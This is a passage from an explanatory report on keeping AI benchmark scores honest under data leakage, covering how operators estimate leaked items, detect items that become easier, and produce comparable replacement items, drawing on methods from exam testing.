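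The cap also limits the error in comparisons between models with different exposure. Suppose two models would both score 60% on unseen items, but one developer's logs contain 30% of the pool and the other's contain none. If the first model gets every leaked item right, it scores 72% and appears 12 points better. Under a 10% cap, its lead is at most four points. If both developers held the same 30%, the models would tie at 72%. The ranking would be correct, but a customer who requires at least 70% would accept both by mistake.

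## Whether coverage can be measured and replacements supplied

To keep coverage under a cap, an operator has to know how quickly the pool's items leak and have enough good new items to replace them. The operator can estimate the leak rate by searching for copies, by watching for items that become easier, or by comparing served items with items held back. Each method misses some leaks. If the new items are harder or easier than the ones they replace, the difference can look like a change in the models. Figures without a cited source are again calculated.

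### Searching for copies

Suppose two people independently search the web for copies of an operator's 1,000 live items. The first finds 40 leaked items. The second finds 30, including 12 (30%) of the first person's 40. If the second person also found 30% of all leaked items, then about 100 items have leaked, although the two people found only 58 between them.

This method, called mark-recapture, comes from biology, where researchers mark the animals they catch and see how many turn up in a second catch. If the searches find A and B items, with M in common, the estimate is

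leaked items ≈ A × B / M.

*Correspondence*, a comment on a related method, gives this formula and Chapman's bias-corrected version, which lowers the estimate to about 97, with a standard error of 16. The true number could easily be anywhere from 65 to 130, so the operator can't tell whether it has exceeded a 10% cap.

The method also assumes that the searches are independent. Epidemiologists use it to count patients from overlapping medical records. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the estimate is too low if a case on one list is more likely to be on the other. This happens whenever some cases are easier to find than others, according to *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data*. Suppose 60 leaked items are on popular websites, where each search finds half of them, and 200 are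 on obscure ones, where each search finds 5%. Each search finds 40 items on average, and 15 or 16 of these turn up in both, so the estimate is about 103 leaked items, when the true number is 260.

If the two people instead divide the web between them, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be too high. A third search can help reveal this dependence. Web searches cannot find items that exist only in a developer's private logs.

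Typing a secret question into a search engine also exposes it. It is safer to download a large collection of training text and search it offline. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes the method behind the contamination figures for Common Crawl given earlier. The method takes overlapping 50-character pieces of a test entry and counts how many appear in the collection. An entry is "dirty" if at least 80% of its pieces appear and "suspicious" if 20% to 80% do. For most tests the method checks only the question, so a dirty entry may have leaked without its answer.

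The share of a test found to be dirty depends heavily on the collection searched. The *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* reports that 1.8% of ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, is dirty in the Pile, an older training collection. The share is 34.1% in DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web pages, and between 3% and 12% in six web crawls from 2025.

Filtering may explain part of the difference. Developers often keep only the pages that a quality filter rates highly, and *Gaperon* (2025) found that some filters rate test questions especially highly. If a developer keeps the top 5% of pages and all the test questions pass the filter, they become about 20 times as common in the training data as in the raw crawl. The share of items in a raw crawl can therefore be a poor guide to what a model is trained on.

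*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) searched training text for near matches to questions from seven benchmarks, to catch the reworded copies that exact searches miss. It lists 36 questions that only this looser search flagged, and manual checks confirmed that several of them had close copies in the training text.

Developers can search their training data for test questions, but they have to search all of it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that 175 of 450 logic questions in its test shared a run of 13 words with the training data. The team had checked its other sources but not the source of these questions, because it assumed that nobody had used it for training. Removing the shared questions changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 percentage points, depending on the model version.

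### Marker strings and watermarks

A canary is a unique string that an operator attaches to its test items. Developers can use it to filter the items out of their training data, and if a model outputs the string, it was almost certainly in the model's training data. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, attaches a 28-character canary to every private item. It searches models' output for exact copies and then for near copies, because a model may get a character wrong or stop early.

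The same marker appears in the benchmark's public files, so a model that reproduces it may have trained only on those. Reproducing the marker is evidence of a private leak only if the developer had no access to the public files, which is hard to establish because anyone can download them. An operator could avoid this ambiguity by giving each month's private items their own unpublished marker, which would also show roughly when the leaked items were written.

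Markers can reveal that items leaked, but not how many. People who copy a question may leave out the marker, and a model can train on a marker without ever reproducing it. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) adds that markers are useless against a developer who deliberately trains on the test. Many benchmarks have no marker. *Excess Separability* (2026) names ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU, all of which feed into widely cited leaderboards.

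A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the wording. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) uses a language model to reword the questions with a hidden statistical pattern, then tests a suspect model for traces of that pattern. Several Llama 3 models scored about as well on reworded ARC-Easy questions as on the originals, so watermarking need not make a benchmark less useful.

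*STAMP Your Content* (2025) releases one rewording of each item and keeps others private. If a model assigns higher probabilities to the released versions than to the private ones, it has probably trained on them. But this comparison can raise too many false alarms. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) measured a rate of 15.8% on MMLU in one setup, when it should have been 5%.

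Items that a model has seen only once or twice are also hard to detect. *Excess Separability* cites a detector that examined models' internal activity. The detector scored 54.0 for items seen once and 51.9 for items seen twice, where 50 is no better than guessing.

### Items that become easier

Exam companies look for signs of leaked items in candidates' answers. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review of research on producing exam questions by computer, notes that leaked items become easier and less able to separate strong candidates from weak ones. A sequential test checks each item repeatedly as answers arrive and flags it if the change is too large to be due to chance.

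Liu and colleagues fit a curve to each item's daily share of wrong answers and flag the item if the curve falls significantly. They simulated a 30-day exam with 400 items, 40 per candidate and 500 candidates a day. In one version, 20 thieves took the exam in the first four days and each remembered ten items. In the other, 20 candidates each shared ten items at random times during the first 25 days. The table shows the results for different speeds at which the answers spread.

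| Leak, and time until half of candidates know the answer | Leaked items caught | False alarms | Average delay | Candidates who know the answer by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organised theft, 14 days | 93.7% | 4.5% | 17.5 days | 58% |
| Organised theft, 1.4 days | 99.4% | 4.1% | 3.5 days | 82% |
| Organised theft, half a day | 98.9% | 4.3% | 5.0 days | 100% |
| Random sharing, 14 days | 67.6% | 2.0% | 12.4 days | 46% |
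| Random sharing, 1.4 days | 98.8% | 4.7% | 3.0 days | 78% |
| Random sharing, half a day | 99.7% | 4.0% | 2.6 days | 98% |

The method catches most leaked items, but only after about half or more of the candidates know the answer.

Liu and colleagues also applied it to about ten days of data from a real adaptive exam and flagged 32 of 2,905 items. They concluded that the exam was fairly secure. But a test with a 5% false-alarm rate should flag about 145 items in a pool that size even if none have leaked. The real false-alarm rate must therefore have been lower, as they accept it may have been over such a short period. Without knowing that rate, an operator cannot turn the number of flags into an estimate of coverage. The formula is

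coverage = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

If a test catches 94% of leaked items and flags 12% of the pool, the coverage estimate depends on how many unleaked items the test wrongly flags. Coverage is about 8% if it wrongly flags 5% of them, and about 11% if it wrongly flags 2%.

An older method, from *A Sequential Procedure for Detecting Compromised Items in the Item Pool*, flagged more than 600 of the same 2,905 items. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, more than 70% of its checks on uncompromised items produced false alarms, against a nominal rate of 5%. A much stricter threshold brought the rate below 5%, but the older method then caught only 37% of the slowest random leaks, compared with 68% for the new method.

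Candidates who already know an answer also tend to respond faster. *Sequential Detection of Compromised Items Using Response Times in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Choe, Zhang and Chang, 2017) found in simulations that adding response times to answers caught more leaked items with fewer false alarms. *Using Response Time to Detect Item Preknowledge in Computer-Based Licensure Examinations* (Qian, Staniewska and colleagues, 2016) compared early and late candidates in two real licensing exams. It flagged two of 111 items and two of 1,172 candidates in one exam, and found no sign of leaks in the other, which was adaptive. *Hybrid Threshold-Based Sequential Procedures for Detecting Compromised Items* (2021) applied sequential tests to another adaptive licensing exam and proposed combining thresholds to catch more leaks without adding false alarms.

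Chen, Lee and Li (2021), in *Item Pool Quality Control in Educational Testing*, limit the expected share of the remaining items that have changed, a measure very close to pool coverage. After each session, they estimate the probability that each item has changed. They keep as many of the least suspicious items as they can without the average probability exceeding a cap, and reviewers check the rest.

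The simulation used a pool of 500 items, with 50 served per session and a cap of 1%. The typical share of changed items left in the pool settled at about 1% after ten sessions. By the twentieth session, the method was flagging about ten items per session, around eight of which had not changed. Replacing all ten would still take far fewer new items than the methods without detection. About two items leak per session in this simulation, so an oldest-first schedule would need around 100 new items per session to keep coverage at 1%. Retiring every item after use would need 50.

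Their method also corrects for changes in the candidates, because stronger candidates make every item look easier, whether or not it has leaked. Chen and colleagues estimate ability from items that nobody has seen before, then check whether the older items were easier than expected for candidates of that ability. This correction matters even more for AI models because they improve so quickly.

The harder problem for AI benchmarks is a shortage of answers. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, each item received an average of 50 answers a day, but in the pool in the worked example, each item appears only about twice in its 43-week life. Even if ten models took every session, the operator would have about 20 answers per item, far too few to detect a leak in most items.

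### Comparing served items with unserved ones

The operator can learn more from the same answers by averaging over many items. *Excess Separability* recommends setting aside a random part of a benchmark when it is built, so that the two parts are equally difficult on average. If a model later scores higher on the served part than on the unserved part, the gap estimates C × Δ, where C is served coverage and Δ is the gain from holding an item.

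This measures score inflation directly. If a model gets 66% on served items and 60% on unserved ones, the inflation is about six points, whatever caused it. But to calculate coverage, the operator also has to know Δ, because the same gap implies 15% coverage if Δ is 0.4 and 60% if Δ is 0.1.

With 500 items in each group, the gap has a standard error of about three points. The operator needs about 2,350 items in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a four-point gap, the amount that 10% coverage adds in the earlier scoring example. The comparison also misses any learning that spreads from leaked items to unserved ones, because that raises both scores. Testing a model through an outside service exposes the unserved items, so the operator can use them for this comparison only once unless it seals the test.

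### Resetting the schedule

The operator can calculate the draw rate from an estimate of coverage. They use the earlier formula for oldest-first replacement to find x, the number of draws per replacement, then multiply x by the replacement rate.

Suppose the operator of the worked schedule measures 15% coverage instead of the planned 10%. Then x is about 0.334, so the collector must be making about 7.8 draws a week instead of five. To return to 10%, the operator has to replace about 36 items a week instead of 23, which shortens each item's lifetime from 43 weeks to 28. If the estimate comes from the two searches that found 40 and 30 items, coverage could be from 6.5% to 13%, and the operator might need 15 to 31 new items a week.

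Recording the age of each leaked item also helps show how items leak. If items leak independently, the leaked share rises smoothly with age. Leaks among new items suggest that some were public before they entered the pool. A sudden jump at one age suggests a bulk leak, because every item that was live at the time would have leaked together. In that case, the operator should shorten lifetimes to allow for bulk leaks instead of raising its estimate of λ.

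### Keeping new items comparable

Replacement items must test the same ability at the same difficulty, or scores from different years will not be comparable. Suppose each generation of items is two points easier than the last. The worked schedule replaces the whole pool every 43 weeks, so scores would rise by 2.4 points a year even if the models didn't improve, and the error would exceed seven points after three years. Leaks at a steady 10% coverage add at most four points in the earlier example, and that error doesn't accumulate.

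Easier new items can also hide leaks. If leaks raise a model's score on the old items by four points but the new items are five points easier, the model will score one point higher on the new items, and the operator may conclude that nothing has leaked.

Exam companies usually correct for differences in difficulty by reusing some old items in the new test. Suppose last year's models scored 60% on the old test, and this year's models score 66% on the reused items but 62% on the new ones. The new items are evidently four points harder, so the operator adds four points to scores on them.

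The correction fails if the shared items leak. Suppose the new items are no harder than the old ones, and this year's models would score 66% on either without leaks. If the models have already seen 30% of the shared items and get all of those right, they score 76% on the shared items. The operator wrongly concludes that the new items are ten points harder and adds ten points to every model's score, including those of models that have seen no leaked items. *Investigating the Impact of Compromised Anchor Items on IRT Equating* (Jurich, DeMars and Goodman, 2012) found this effect in simulated exams, where cheating raised the adjusted scores of everyone who took the leaked version. The errors also accumulate, so if leaks add four points each time the operator links one test to the next, three links add 12 points.

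Shared items also leak much faster than the rest of the pool. If the same ten items appear in every session and the collector keeps a tenth of what it sees, it will hold about 65% of them after ten sessions, but only about 5% of the whole pool.

Unlike a person sitting an exam, a model can take two tests without remembering the first, so a benchmark's operator can test the same old model on both the old and new items. The model has not changed, so any difference between the scores comes from the items or from chance. If the model's weights are published, the operator can run it on its own computers, and no items leak as long as those computers stay secure. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new items, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points. The model's training cutoff should be earlier than the oldest item, and several models are better than one because the new items may suit some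 models more than others. Old models are less useful for very hard items, since they may fail nearly all of them in both sets.

### Producing new items

Writing items by hand is slow. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates that building a financial benchmark for AI agents takes hundreds of expert-hours. The expert-written sets it describes have 407 to 635 questions, which suggests very roughly an hour per question. At that rate, the worked schedule's 23 new items a week would take more than half of one expert's working time. An operator that assumes every served item leaks would need 233 new items a week, or about six full-time experts.

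Duolingo uses a language model to write items for its English test to specifications set by experts, and software screens the items for length, spelling and grammar. According to von Davier and colleagues, reviewers then check each item's quality and facts, revising or discarding weak ones, and the items go through two more reviews for unfair or culturally sensitive content. Duolingo tries out the surviving items on test takers to measure their difficulty before adding them to the bank. An operator of a private AI benchmark should try out new items only on models it can run itself, because using outside services would expose the items.

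The process still depends on how quickly people can review new items. Von Davier and colleagues note that slower review leaves fewer items to choose from, which raises the exposure of the most-used ones. Duolingo also tracks how many items reviewers edit or reject, because high numbers can be a sign of a fault in the generator.

LiveSearch keeps the same questions and updates their answers. Each question asks for a current financial figure, such as a company's latest share price, and comes with a program that looks up the answer in a professional database every day. A language model helps to choose and word the questions, but never supplies the answers. Wang and colleagues followed 109 questions for three days in September 2026, and 76 of the answers changed at least once. Someone who copied all the answers on one day would have been right on 39% of the questions the next day and 35% the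 day after.

This protects the answers but not the questions. Many of the models' mistakes came from using the wrong definition or the wrong trading day, so a model trained on leaked questions could learn which source and definition to use and keep that advantage after the answers changed. The questions also share templates, with one company swapped for another. The method works only where reliable data changes often. It can't refresh a mathematics problem, and even in finance some answers, such as interest rates, hardly moved. The database is also proprietary, so outsiders can't freely run the programs.

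News events are another steady source of questions. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) uses questions about dated events to test whether models adopt false claims from passages written by a language model. One set has 1,827 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024, and another has 1,802 about events from November 2024 to April 2026. The last five months of the second period supplied 902 questions, or about 42 a week, nearly twice as many as the worked schedule needs.

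Lai and Huang recommend reporting results for old and new sets separately, because replacing questions changes their difficulty as well as the period they cover. In their own results, GPT-5.1 was given the same instructions for both sets but adopted the false claim on 43% of the older questions and 92% of the newer ones, mainly because it could seldom answer the newer ones from memory. An operator that replaced the old set with the new one and reported a single trend would have shown the error rate more than doubling, although the model had not changed.
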